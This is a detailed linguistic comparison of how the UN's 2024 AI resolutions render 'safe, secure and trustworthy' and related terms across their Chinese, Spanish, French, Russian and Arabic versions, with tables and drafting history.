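There is also good evidence that the translators chose *bixu* out of stylistic habit. It occurs six times in the Chinese version. Two of those, both in paragraph 5, translate an English "must" about human rights, but the other four have no "must" in the English. One of the four is in the definition. Another says that approaches to governing AI "must" be based on international law, where the English only describes the approaches under discussion as based on it. The third turns "the importance of continuing the discussion" in paragraph 8 into a statement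 that discussion must continue, and the fourth does the same with fairer access to AI's benefits in paragraph 9. A political motive is unlikely to explain a stronger commitment to keep talking. The translators seem to have used *bixu* whenever they wanted a firm verb for a loosely structured English sentence.

Paragraph 2 has a similar problem, which matters more because the numbered paragraphs contain what the Assembly decided. In the English version, governments stress the need "for the standard of" safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems to promote, not hinder, digital transformation. This seems to mean that nobody should use the standard as a barrier, which was a natural worry for developing countries. The Chinese version calls for drawing up standards for such systems. The Spanish version omits the word "standard" and stresses the need for the systems themselves. A delegate who wanted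 the UN to work on technical standards would find much better support in the Chinese version than in the other two.

### How Spanish lost an adjective

The Spanish draft, the UN General Assembly's *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros, protegidos y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024), used three adjectives, with *protegidos* ("protected") where the English has "secure". The adopted resolution omits *protegidos* from the phrase, both in the title and throughout the text, leaving only *seguros* and *fiables*.

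The codes at the foot of each document's first page help to date the change. They end in two dates, which appear to record when UN staff processed that language version. The dates are 15 and 18 March 2024 on the Spanish draft, and 3 and 5 April on the Spanish resolution. When the Assembly adopted the resolution on 21 March, the Spanish text in front of governments therefore still had a word for "secure", and the version without it appeared about two weeks later.

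*Protegidos* was removed too thoroughly for this to be a typing error, so someone evidently decided that the Spanish was better without it. The English phrase had not changed, so matching the Spanish to it would have been a reason to keep the word. The UN does not seem to have published a reason for the removal, and no one at the meeting proposed an amendment.

The Spanish loses less than it seems to, because *seguro* covers both "safe" and "secure". A reader of *sistemas seguros* can understand that the hospital in the earlier example should protect its server as well as check its chatbot's answers. In one respect the Spanish is closer to the English than the Chinese is, because it does not replace "secure" with an unrelated quality. But a reader who sees only *seguros y fiables* cannot tell that the English has three conditions, and 6(f) does not help, since *seguridad de los sistemas de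 inteligencia artificial* is as ambiguous as its Chinese counterpart.

The Spanish also merges a second pair, "trustworthy" and "reliable". It uses *fiables* for "trustworthy" in the three-adjective phrase, for "reliable" in the definition and for "trusted" in paragraph 7. The Chinese distinguishes "reliable" from "trustworthy" but merges "reliable" with "secure", a pair the Spanish keeps distinct. The definition is circular in Spanish too, because it defines *sistemas fiables* as *fiables*.

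The most consequential difference in the Spanish text is in paragraph 5 and, like the Chinese "must", does not involve the words "safe" or "secure". The English paragraph calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with "international human rights law". The Spanish draft has *derecho internacional*, "international law", and the editors who removed *protegidos* throughout did not change it in the resolution. International law is a much wider category that includes rules on trade, diplomatic immunity and the use of force, so a Spanish-speaking diplomat could in principle object to an AI system on grounds that the English paragraph does not cover.

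Readers can still come across the earlier wording. *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI governance documents, reproduces the English draft and gives the draft's date, 11 March, as the date of enactment. Using the draft does little harm in English, but the Spanish draft has a different title from the final resolution, with an extra adjective. Some academic writing in Spanish still cites the resolution under the three-adjective title. The UN has kept to the shorter form, which appears in the General Assembly's *Mandato y modalidades para el establecimiento y funcionamiento del Panel Científico Internacional* (2025), the August 2025 resolution that set up a scientific panel on AI.

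### Why *kekao*?

No published explanation of the Chinese choice has surfaced either, whether from the translators or in a terminology record that predates the resolution. The Chinese draft has the same two dates as the Spanish one, 15 and 18 March, so it was probably ready three days before the Assembly met. It already used *kekao* for "secure" and *bixu* for "are such that they are", so neither word was introduced after adoption.

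The editors saw *kekao* and kept it, though they changed another of the three adjectives. In one place in paragraph 7, the Chinese draft had a shorter word for "trustworthy", 可信 (*kexin*), which the editors replaced with the longer form used everywhere else. They also reworked much of the surrounding text, including 6(f), where they changed "risk management" to something closer to "risk control".

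When "safe" or "secure" appears alone, UN translators normally use *anquan* for either. The Chinese title of the Global Compact for *Safe*, Orderly and Regular Migration uses *anquan*, and so does the Chinese for the "open, *secure*, stable" digital environment that governments discuss in the UN's cybersecurity talks. This earlier usage creates a difficulty when both words appear in one phrase, because a translator who follows both precedents uses *anquan* twice.

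The UN already had another way to distinguish the two words in Chinese. At the same meeting on 21 March, the Assembly extended the term of the Under-Secretary-General for Safety and Security, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The Chinese name of that official's department, 安全和安保部, uses *anquan* for safety and *anbao*, the word from the nuclear glossaries, for security. But *anbao* is a noun that suggests guards and checkpoints, so it would be awkward as a description of software.

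A better candidate comes from the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which resolution 78/265 cites repeatedly. One of the Agenda's targets calls for "safe and secure working environments", and the official Chinese for "safe and secure" is 安全和有保障, "*anquan* and with guarantees". *You baozhang* (有保障) works well as an adjective. It is vague and suggests job security more than computer security, but it would have given "secure" a word that the definition did not need for anything else.

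The most likely reason for *kekao* is that *anquan kekao* is a stock pairing in Chinese. Manufacturers use it to describe lifts, cars and gas boilers, much as an English advertisement might call something "safe and reliable". A translator who had written *anquan* and needed another adjective of about the same weight would readily think of *kekao*. The meeting was only days away, so there was little time to look for a more exact word.

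China's State Council had already used this pairing in its 2017 plan for developing AI, which promised to ensure that the technology develops in an *anquan*, *kekao* and controllable way (安全、可靠、可控). President Xi Jinping repeated the formula the following year. The UN's Chinese phrase opens with the same two adjectives in the same order, so officials in Beijing would have found it familiar and had no reason to object.

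Chinese diplomats may have asked for the wording. It is equally possible that a translator picked it up from Chinese policy documents, or that the State Council and the translator both used an ordinary idiom. The dates fit all three explanations. China became a sponsor between 11 and 21 March, so its diplomats may have seen the Chinese draft before they signed on, or may have decided based on the English. The public record shows no sign that they asked for the wording, and the idiom is common enough to explain the choice without a request.

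The case for outside influence is even weaker for the Spanish translation. The *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists Argentina, Chile and the Dominican Republic among the governments that endorsed the proposal on 14 March. The earliest date on the Spanish draft is a day later, so they had presumably been working from the English. They had no obvious reason to want "secure" removed.

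Spanish editors had precedents for merging "safe" and "secure". The UN's Department of Safety and Security is usually called the *Departamento de Seguridad* in Spanish. But for the "safe and secure" workplaces of the 2030 Agenda, UN translators used two terms, *seguro y sin riesgos* ("safe and without risks"). The resolution's translators also condensed other strings of near-synonyms, and twice in the preamble they translated "deployment and use" as *utilización* ("use").

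The shorter phrase was also in circulation before the UN's editors adopted it. *La Asamblea General adopta una resolución histórica sobre la IA*, a Spanish news report on the resolution's adoption without a vote that Thursday, has "seguros y fiables" in quotation marks. Día a Día gave the title as *una IA segura y confiable*, again with two adjectives. Both writers seem to have felt that *seguro* was enough, and the UN's editors may also have found *protegidos* redundant.

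## The March 2024 UN resolution in French, Russian and Arabic

The French, Russian and Arabic translations of Resolution 78/265 keep three adjectives, whereas UN editors cut the Spanish phrase to two. In each of the three languages, the adjective for "secure" means roughly "protected" or "secured", so readers can tell that the resolution calls for protection as well as safety.

The translations still don't match the English consistently. The French translators used different adjectives for "safe" and "secure" but one noun for both "safety" and "security". The Russian translators used *bezopasnost* (безопасность), which can mean either safety or security, in several places where the English mentions neither. The Arabic words for "safe" and "secure" share a root, but the Arabic translation is the only one with separate nouns for "safety" and "security".

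### French

The French phrase is *sûrs, sécurisés et dignes de confiance* in the draft that governments had when they adopted the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Saisir les possibilités offertes par des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle* (2024). The dates at the foot of its first page, 15 and 18 March, match those on the Chinese and Spanish drafts. The adopted title has the same three adjectives in the official volume of that session's resolutions, the UN General Assembly's *Résolutions et décisions adoptées par l’Assemblée générale* (2024), so the French editors kept their word for "secure" in the title when the Spanish editors dropped theirs. The rest of the French wording below comes from the draft.

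*Sûr* is the everyday word for "safe", but it also means "certain" or "dependable", so a French speaker can call a neighbourhood, a fact or a friend *sûr*. *Sécurisé* is the past participle of *sécuriser*, "to make secure", and describes something that someone has protected, such as an online payment. Both words come from the Latin *securus*, as does the English "secure". If a hospital's chatbot gives correct answers but runs on a badly protected server, a French reader can call its advice *sûr* and still complain that the system is not *sécurisé*.

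*Dignes de confiance* means "worthy of trust" and was already an established translation of "trustworthy" in AI policy. A French document from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses it for "trustworthy AI". Using this phrase for "trustworthy" meant that *fiable* could translate "reliable" in the preamble's definition. French is the only one of the five translations that repeats none of the main adjectives in the list of qualities that defines them, so its definition is not circular.

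The nouns are less exact. In French, the IAEA uses *sûreté* for nuclear safety and *sécurité* for nuclear security, but the AI resolution's translators used *sécurité* for the two kinds of security in paragraph 6(f) and for "online safety" in 6(p). A reader of 6(p) can't tell from the noun whether governments should worry more about children seeing harmful material or about criminals stealing passwords.

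French UN translators generally follow the custom of each field. In the same volume of resolutions, road safety is *sécurité routière*, while a resolution on Ukraine's nuclear sites has *sûreté et sécurité* in its title. In a passage on piracy off West Africa, the UN General Assembly's "maritime safety and security" becomes *la sûreté et la sécurité maritimes*. AI was too new to have a settled custom, and *sécurité en ligne* is the ordinary French for online safety, so the translators had little reason to use *sûreté*.

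The French draft also omits a security term that the other versions keep. In English, paragraph 6(b) encourages measures to find and reduce "vulnerabilities and risks" before a system is deployed, but the French mentions only *risques*. In computing, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, such as a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a patient's file. "Risks" includes such weaknesses, but a developer who reads only that word is less likely to be reminded to look for them. The translators did keep *vulnérabilités techniques* in 6(c), which deals with reporting problems after release.

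### Russian

In the Russian text of the UN General Assembly resolution, AI systems should be безопасные, защищенные и надежные (*bezopasnye, zashchishchennye i nadezhnye*). The first adjective combines "without" and "danger". The second is the past participle of the verb "to protect". The third comes from *nadezhda*, "hope", and describes someone or something reliable.

The Russian *bezopasny* could have covered both "safe" and "secure", as *seguro* does in Spanish. The translators added *zashchishchenny* ("protected"), which made protection a separate condition and has almost the same meaning as the discarded Spanish *protegidos*. A language with one ordinary noun for safety and security can therefore still distinguish "safe" from "secure".

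The Russian phrase conveys "trustworthy" less well. *Nadezhny* translates "trustworthy" in the three-adjective phrase, "reliable" in the definition and "trusted" in paragraph 7, on data flows between countries. In English, a recruitment program that ranks job applicants consistently is reliable, but it is not trustworthy if its maker secretly sells their personal details. A Russian speaker can call a loyal friend *nadezhny* and might refuse to use the word for the program's maker, but when it describes a machine, it mainly suggests that the machine works and keeps working.

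The translators could have used a literal equivalent, *zasluzhivayushchy doveriya* (заслуживающий доверия), "deserving of trust", but it is long and they would have had to repeat it more than 20 times. They also did not use *doverennye* (доверенные), "trusted", the shorter word that Russia's national AI strategy, as revised in February 2024, uses for AI technologies that meet its standards. The Russian phrase, unlike the Chinese one, therefore does not match the government's own wording.

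### "Safeguards" become *bezopasnost*

The English resolution uses the nouns "safety" and "security" only three times in total, twice in 6(f) and once in 6(p), while the Russian uses *bezopasnost* ten times. Three of these translate the English nouns, and one comes from paragraph 8, where the translators turned the three adjectives into nouns. The other six come from "safeguards", which the translators rendered each time as *mery bezopasnosti* (меры безопасности), "measures of safety/security", or a slightly longer form of it.

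A safeguard is a precaution against any kind of harm, including unfairness or a violation of someone's rights. The French translators translated "safeguards" as *garanties* ("guarantees"), the Arabic translators as *damanat* (ضمانات), which also means "guarantees", and the Spanish translators as *salvaguardias*. The Chinese translation is 保障措施, "protective measures", which doesn't contain *anquan*. Only the Russian translators used their language's main word for safety and security.

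The Russian wording is oddest in 6(i), which encourages "appropriate safeguards to respect intellectual property rights". In English, checking whether a book is under copyright before training an AI model on it is plainly a safeguard. The Russian term, *mery bezopasnosti*, is more likely to make readers think of locks, passwords or rules for handling chemicals. In 6(l) the safeguards are assessments that protect human rights, such as a city checking whether its benefits software rejects disabled applicants too often. The Russian text makes this check a "measure of *bezopasnost*", though few people would call it safety or security in English.

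The UN already had a Russian word that avoided this. Nuclear "safeguards" are the inspections and other checks the IAEA uses to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the standard Russian term for them is *garantii* (гарантии), "guarantees". The translators may have thought *garantii* sounded too much like promises to be used for a list of technical precautions.

The Russian translation makes *bezopasnost* seem a more prominent theme than safety or security is in the English. A government that wanted to present AI governance mainly as a security matter could point out how often the word appears, but the argument would be weak. *Mery bezopasnosti* is an everyday phrase that can refer to precautions in a school laboratory or guards at an airport, and the surrounding sentences make clear that 6(i) is about copyright and 6(l) about human rights.

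### Arabic

The phrase in the UN General Assembly's Arabic text is المأمونة والمؤمَّنة والموثوقة (*al-ma'muna wal-mu'ammana wal-mawthuqa*). Most Arabic words combine a root, usually of three consonants, with a pattern of vowels and extra letters. The words for "safe" and "secure" share the root '-m-n, where the apostrophe marks a catch in the throat. The same root produces *aman* and *amn*, the IAEA's words for nuclear safety and nuclear security.

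*Ma'mun*, the masculine form of the first adjective, describes something people can feel safe with. It can also mean "trusted", as in the name of the ninth-century caliph al-Ma'mun. *Mu'amman* comes from a verb meaning "to make safe" and means "secured", or "insured" when it describes a car or a house. *Mawthuq* has a different root, w-th-q, which concerns trust and reliance. *Mithaq*, the Arabic word used for the UN Charter, comes from the same root.

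The Arabic words for "safe" and "secure" look alike, and the word for "secure", *mu'ammana*, can also be misread. In the UN text, a small mark over the *m* shows that it is doubled. Everyday Arabic usually leaves such marks out, and without it the same letters can spell *mu'mina*, "believing". Nobody would seriously think the resolution meant "believing", but newspaper readers will pause over the word if the mark is missing.

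Grammatically, *ma'muna* describes what a system is like, while *mu'ammana* describes what somebody has done to it. An Arabic reader who notices the difference can say that the hospital's chatbot gives safe advice but runs on a server that nobody has secured. The two adjectives sound so similar, however, that a reader might also take them as one idea repeated for emphasis.

The words for "secure" in the three versions, *sécurisé*, *zashchishchenny* and *mu'amman*, are participles, as *protegidos* was, and they too imply that someone has taken steps to protect the system. The English "secure" describes the system's condition, however it came about. A model on an old computer with no network connection may be secure simply because no thief knows it exists, but a French speaker would probably hesitate to call it *sécurisé*. The difference is slight, but the participles suit a resolution that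 asks governments to invest in protective measures.

Like the Russian, the Arabic uses one word for both "trustworthy" and "reliable". That word, *mawthuqa*, appears in the three-adjective phrase and in the definition, and also describes the "trusted" data flows of paragraph 7. It suggests a machine that people trust, whereas the Russian *nadezhny* mainly suggests a dependable one. However, engineers use the related noun *mawthuqiyya* for technical reliability, and the translators used it for "reliability" in 6(k).

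### Paragraph 6(f)

The table shows how the French, Russian and Arabic versions translate the terms in paragraph 6(f), on investment in safeguards, along with "securing data" from 6(e) and "online safety" from 6(p). The French wording is from the draft.

| English | French | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeguards | *garanties*, "guarantees" | меры обеспечения безопасности, "measures to ensure *bezopasnost*" | ضمانات, "guarantees" |
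| physical security | *sécurité physique* | физическая безопасность, "physical *bezopasnost*" | الأمن المادي, "material *amn*" |
| artificial intelligence systems security | *sécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* | безопасность систем искусственного интеллекта, "*bezopasnost* of AI systems" | أمن نظم الذكاء الاصطناعي, "*amn* of AI systems" |
| risk management | *gestion des risques* | управление рисками | إدارة المخاطر |
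| securing data, 6(e) | *sécurisation des données*, "making data secure" | защита данных, "protection of data" | تأمين البيانات, "making data secure" |
| online safety, 6(p) | *sécurité en ligne* | безопасность в интернете, "*bezopasnost* on the internet" | السلامة على الإنترنت, "*salama* on the internet" |

The Arabic translation is the clearest. The translators used *amn* for both kinds of security, as the IAEA does. For online safety they used *salama* (السلامة), from a root to do with soundness and freedom from harm, rather than *aman*, the IAEA's word for nuclear safety. *Salama* is a broad word, and the translators also used it in the preamble for the "integrity" of information. But Arabic readers can tell from the nouns that 6(f) and 6(p) concern different things, which readers of the French, Russian, Chinese and Spanish versions cannot.

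The Russian is the hardest to interpret because readers from different professions could understand it differently. Cybersecurity specialists would probably read *bezopasnost* of AI systems as security, its usual meaning in their field. Nuclear specialists know the IAEA's convention, in which *bezopasnost* alone means safety and adding "physical" makes it mean security. If they applied that convention to 6(f), they would read it as "physical security" followed by the *safety* of AI systems.

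The translators used a more exact word for "secure" in paragraph 8. There they turned the three adjectives into nouns, writing *bezopasnost* for "safe" and *zashchishchennost* (защищенность), "the state of being protected", for "secure". In paragraph 6(f), however, they translated "security" as *bezopasnost*, the noun they used for safety in paragraph 8.

In Russian, as in Chinese, a ministry that tests whether chatbots give lethal advice could count this as work on the *bezopasnost* of AI systems. In Arabic, as in English, it would more naturally cite "risk management". In French, it is debatable whether such testing counts as work on the *sécurité* of systems. *Sécurité des systèmes* normally suggests protection from attackers, but the Canadian government's notice on the Bletchley summit translated "safety-test" as *tester la sécurité*.

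The Russian text of 6(f) also groups physical security, systems security and risk management as measures to ensure *bezopasnost*, whereas the English groups them as kinds of safeguard. For a Russian-speaking official, almost any investment under 6(f), even in risk management, is therefore an investment in *bezopasnost*.

### Three passages from the previous comparison

The French, Russian and Arabic versions also help show which oddities in the Chinese and Spanish versions came from the translators and which came from the English.

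The Chinese translators moved the list of qualities out of the definition and introduced it with "must". The French, Russian and Arabic translators kept it inside the definition, as the Spanish did. The French has a single chain of verbs after *qui* ("which"), the Russian links the list to the definition with "and which are", and the Arabic does the same with a relative clause. Translators into four languages therefore read the clumsy English sentence the same way, which makes it more likely that the drafters meant it that way. Of the five translations, only the Chinese presents explainability as a requirement.

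The reference to "the standard of" safe, secure and trustworthy systems in paragraph 2 caused trouble almost everywhere:

- The Arabic follows the English closely and asks that the standard promote digital transformation and not hinder it.
- The French draft and the Chinese call for new standards.
- The Russian calls for the creation of such systems and, like the Spanish, does not mention a standard.

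The translations differ so much that the English wording is the most likely source of the problem. A delegate who wanted the UN to work on technical standards could quote the French draft as well as the Chinese one.

In paragraph 5, the French, Russian and Arabic translators all wrote "international human rights law", as in the English. Only the Spanish has the broader "international law", so that wording was a slip in that translation.

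### The six versions together

The table shows how each version translates the three adjectives and "reliable" from the definition. The last column counts the different words. The French comes from the draft, but the three adjectives are the same in the adopted title. The UN library also lists a German translation, but German is not an official UN language.

| Version | Safe | Secure | Trustworthy | Reliable | Distinct words |
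|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | safe | secure | trustworthy | reliable | 4 |
| French | *sûrs* | *sécurisés* | *dignes de confiance* | *fiables* | 4 |
| Russian | безопасные | защищенные | надежные | надежные | 3 |
| Arabic | مأمونة | مؤمَّنة | موثوقة | موثوقة | 3 |
| Chinese | 安全 | 可靠 | 值得信赖 | 可靠 | 3 |
| Spanish | *seguros* | no separate word | *fiables* | *fiables* | 2 |

The table shows which of the English words "safe", "secure", "trustworthy" and "reliable" a reader of each version can still tell apart. French readers can distinguish all four. Russian and Arabic readers lose only the difference between "trustworthy" and "reliable", and Chinese readers lose only the difference between "secure" and "reliable". Spanish readers lose the difference between "trustworthy" and "reliable", and also between "safe" and "secure" if *seguros* counts as standing for both.

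The equal scores for Russian, Arabic and Chinese are misleading on security. The Russian and Arabic words for "secure" mean "protected" and "secured". The Chinese word, *kekao*, gets a point in the table because it differs from the word for "safe", but it means "reliable". If the test required a separate adjective that expresses protection, the French, Russian and Arabic versions would pass and the Chinese and Spanish would fail.

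Counting nouns would change the ranking. The English uses "security" in 6(f) and "safety" in 6(p), and the Arabic also uses two nouns, *amn* and *salama*. The French, Russian, Chinese and Spanish each use one noun for both. By this count, the French falls from a perfect score to the same level as the Spanish, and only the Arabic keeps the English distinction.

Readers of a translation that merges "safe" and "secure" into one adjective can still learn about both kinds of danger from the resolution's preamble. It warns about the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI, and about both accidents and threats from "malicious actors". The first danger in each pair belongs mainly to safety and the second to security. All five translations preserve both. The Spanish, which has one adjective fewer than the English, refers to *accidentes* and *actores malintencionados*, and the Chinese refers to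 事故 ("accidents") and 恶意行为者 ("malicious actors").

More words do not guarantee a clearer commitment either. English readers have four, but the definition does not explain what "secure" requires, and many would probably read "safe, secure" as a pair of near-synonyms. French readers could do the same with *sûrs, sécurisés*. A test of whether readers distinguish the terms would give readers of each version the same cases, such as the hospital's unprotected server, and ask whether the system met the resolution's description. No such test seems to have been published, so the table can show only which distinctions the translators made available.

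## The July 2024 resolution led by China and later UN texts

Three months after the March resolution, China proposed resolution 78/311, in which the General Assembly asked governments to help developing countries build the skills, infrastructure and research ties they need to use AI. China's diplomats led the drafting and could have introduced their government's own vocabulary, but the resolution repeats the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". The Chinese draft again uses *kekao* ("reliable") for "secure".

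### A Chinese proposal written in English

China and 27 other states submitted the draft, dated 25 June 2024. The first sponsors included Cuba, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran and Pakistan, but not Russia or any Western government. More than 140 countries had signed on by the day of adoption, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The United States supported the text, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July, at the session's 97th plenary meeting, according to the UN General Assembly's library record.

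The UN General Assembly's English copy of the draft is marked "Original: English", and the Chinese, French and Spanish copies also name English as the original. Chinese officials may well have worked out their aims in Chinese first, but they submitted an English text, which UN translators put into Chinese. The Chinese version of China's resolution is therefore a translation, like the Chinese version of the American one.

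The translation of one slogan supports this. The English draft refers to "the principle of artificial intelligence for good for all", and the UN General Assembly's Chinese draft has 人工智能造福所有人, "AI to benefit everyone". Chinese officials often use the slogan 智能向善, literally "intelligence towards good", which the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs translates as "AI for good". If the Chinese mission had supplied a Chinese text, it would probably have kept its government's slogan.

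The translators had little time. The codes at the foot of the Chinese and French drafts contain the dates 27 and 28 June, and 28 June was the last working day before the meeting. The French draft, the UN General Assembly's *Intensifier la coopération internationale en matière de renforcement des capacités* (2024), contains two different translations of "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented information society" in a row. A translator probably pasted in an established translation from an older UN text and forgot to delete a new one.

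China also used English when it followed up on the resolution. In October 2024 its UN ambassador sent the Secretary-General a letter with a national action plan on AI capacity-building, and the General Assembly's Russian copy of the letter lists English as the original language.

### What the drafters copied and what they dropped

The adopted English text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), uses the three adjectives five times, including once in the preamble, where the Assembly reaffirms the March resolution by title. The nouns "safety" and "security" do not appear, so the July resolution has no counterpart to paragraph 6(f) of the March text, which lists physical security and the security of AI systems separately. Readers can interpret "secure" in the July resolution only from the adjective itself and the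 list of qualities that follows it.

The March and July resolutions both name the same eleven stages in a system's life and then list the systems' qualities. The July list of qualities is shorter.

| Quality | March 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| human-centric | yes | yes |
| reliable | yes | yes |
| explainable | yes | yes |
| ethical | yes | yes |
| inclusive | yes | yes |
| respectful of human rights and international law | yes | yes |
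| privacy preserving | yes | no |
| oriented towards sustainable development | yes | no |
| responsible | yes | no |

The loss of "privacy preserving" matters most here because it was the quality closest to security. The word "privacy" does not appear in the July resolution. Suppose a clinic's diagnostic software passes patients' records to an advertising firm. Under the March definition, the software lacks one of the listed qualities. Under the July list, a critic would need the extra step of arguing that the software violates human rights, which include privacy, and would probably succeed.

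The change is weak evidence that China objects to privacy, since the 2023 initiative from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for "personal privacy and data security" in the development and use of AI. The other two deletions matter even less, because the resolution still refers to AI systems "for sustainable development" and to the "responsible use" of digital tools. No public explanation of the cuts has surfaced, and the drafters may have wanted a shorter list in a resolution about capacity-building.

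The drafters also changed the sentence from a claim about one class of AI systems to a recommendation about AI systems in general. In March, they defined the class and claimed that it could speed up development. In July, they wrote that AI systems "should be" safe, secure and trustworthy. In a further clause, they wrote that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes.

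The phrase has a more practical role in paragraph 6, where the Assembly calls for fair, open and non-discriminatory business conditions for AI systems that the three adjectives describe. The call matches the complaint in China's 2023 initiative about "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI. But the adjectives also limit which systems the call covers. A government that bans a foreign chatbot from its officials' phones for fear of data theft can argue that the call does not apply because the chatbot is not "secure".

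The same government could also make this argument from the Chinese version. The adjective *kekao* would not help it much, because a chatbot can work dependably while leaking data, but *anquan* would, since Chinese speakers routinely use it for data security. In paragraph 6, the merged meaning of *anquan* therefore makes up for the missing word.

### One broken sentence, five repairs

The July resolution keeps the phrase "are such that they are" from the March resolution but not the sentence around it. The resulting sentence is hard to parse: AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy, "whose life cycle includes" eleven stages, "are such that they are" human-centric, followed by other qualities. Each translator had to decide whether "should" also applies to the list that begins with "human-centric".

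The table shows these translations. The Russian and Arabic come from the adopted resolution, and the Chinese, French and Spanish come from the drafts that governments had before them on 1 July.

| Version | The three adjectives | Verb before them | Words that introduce the list of qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | safe, secure and trustworthy | should be | "are such that they are" |
| Chinese, draft | 安全、可靠和值得信赖 | 应, "should [be]" | 这些系统必须, "these systems must [be]" |
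| French, draft | *sûrs, sécurisés et dignes de confiance* | *doivent être*, "must be" | *et donc être*, "and therefore be", still governed by "must" |
| Russian | безопасными, защищенными и надежными | должны быть, "should/must be" | они должны быть, "they should/must be" |
| Arabic | مأمونة ومؤمَّنة وموثوقة | ينبغي أن تكون, "should be" | والتي تكون, "and which are" |
| Spanish, draft | *seguros y fiables* | *deben ser*, "should/must be" | *están* and *son*, "are" |

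All five translations use the same words for the three adjectives as in March, and the Spanish again has only two. The verbs changed more. In March, only the Chinese translators turned the list of qualities into requirements, but in July the French and Russian translators did too. The Arabic and Spanish translators still treated the list as a description.

In the UN General Assembly's Russian text, the requirement extends to a system's life cycle, which *dolzhen vklyuchat* (должен включать), "should/must include", all eleven stages, one of which is sale. Taken literally, this means a free translation program that nobody ever sells would fall short of what the Assembly recommends, which no government can have wanted. The translator evidently applied one verb to the whole sentence because the English did not make clear where to stop.

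The French draft has a subtler change. The English uses "should" for AI systems and, a few lines later, for member states, which "should enjoy equal opportunities" in AI. The French uses *doivent*, which is closer to "must", for the systems, but *devraient*, the usual equivalent of "should", for the member states. A French-speaking diplomat could therefore argue that safety is an obligation and equal opportunity only an aspiration.

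The Chinese sentence uses *kekao* ("reliable") twice, with different force. In the first half, AI systems "should" be *anquan*, *kekao* and worthy of trust; in the second, they "must" be people-centred, *kekao*, explainable and so on. If "must" is stronger than "should", reliability is only recommended in the first half but compulsory in the second. The English version avoids this inconsistency because it uses "secure" in the first half and "reliable" in the second.

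The July draft is further evidence that the Chinese "must" is a habit of style. The word *bixu* (必须) occurs five times, but only once where the English has "must", in the paragraph on respect for international law. Three other uses replace phrases about importance. For example, "stressing the importance of providing" public and private money becomes a statement that governments and others must provide it. The fifth use is in the list of qualities.

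The Spanish draft of the UN General Assembly's resolution, *Aumentar la cooperación internacional para la creación de capacidad* (2024), says that AI systems, which "are" people-centred, *fiables* (reliable) and explainable, "must be" *seguros y fiables*. The sentence describes all AI systems as reliable and then requires them to become reliable. It can also be read as claiming that every system is already explainable and ethical, which no delegation would have defended.

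Russian again uses *bezopasnost* where the English has "safeguards". The preamble warns against systems designed or used "without adequate safeguards", which the Russian renders as "without observing proper measures of *bezopasnost*". The Russian therefore contains a noun for safety or security, although the English resolution uses neither "safety" nor "security". The other four translations again do not use such a noun.

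### China's own formula

Chinese officials have their own formula for good AI and publish it in both Chinese and English, so it is easy to compare with the UN phrase. In November 2025 China (2025) sent a UN commission on science and technology several of its AI policy documents, with both versions in the same file. They include the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024. The World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, issued the declaration three days after the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311.

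The declaration's English version also appears on a city government website, where the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office published it as the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024). A year later, the same conference produced the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. All three documents use the same four Chinese nouns.

| Document | Chinese | Official English |
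|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 | "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | 安全性、可靠性、可控性和公平性 | "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | 安全性、可靠性、可控性和公平性 | "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness" |

*Anquanxing* (安全性), the quality of being *anquan*, was translated as "secure" in the 2023 initiative and as "safety" in the 2024 Shanghai Declaration, although the Chinese had not changed. In the Chinese foreign ministry's text of the initiative, *anquan* occurs six times, and the English uses "secure" or "security" each time and never uses "safety". One of these translations, "ensuring social security", sounds like a reference to welfare benefits such as pensions, but the Chinese means protecting society from danger. The Shanghai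 Declaration uses "safety" eight times, "security" three times and "cybersecurity" once.

The Chinese texts do not show that China moved from a security agenda to a safety agenda within nine months, though an English reader could easily conclude that it had. More likely, the Bletchley summit had made "AI safety" the usual English name for the subject, and translators adopted it. Different offices may also have translated the two documents.

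The declaration's section on "Maintaining AI safety" is mostly about security in the sense used here, despite its English heading. It covers data protection, hackers, malware, disinformation, terrorists and the theft of personal information. The declaration also calls for risk testing and human supervision, which would help against accidents too, but it does not mention accidents by name.

The declaration's translators could clearly tell "safety" and "security" apart. They translated *anquanxing* as "safety" in the opening list but as "security" in the passage on hacking, which refers to "the security and reliability of systems and applications". They also used both words for *anquan* in the phrase "AI safety, especially [...] data security". Chinese officials who work in English choose between the words by subject, much as a native speaker would, and someone who reads only the Chinese has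 to infer the intended sense from context.

*Kekao* is translated more consistently, as "reliable" or "reliability" in all three versions of the formula. By the Chinese government's own practice, the UN's 安全、可靠和值得信赖 would be translated back into English as "safe, reliable and trustworthy" or "secure, reliable and trustworthy", neither of which is the phrase the Assembly adopted.

"Trustworthy" is used less consistently. Both the initiative and the declaration call for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and both add 可信赖, "can be trusted". The English version has "trustworthy" in the 2023 initiative and "reliable" in the 2024 declaration. "Reliable" merges two ideas that are distinct in the Chinese, so the English texts can also lose distinctions.

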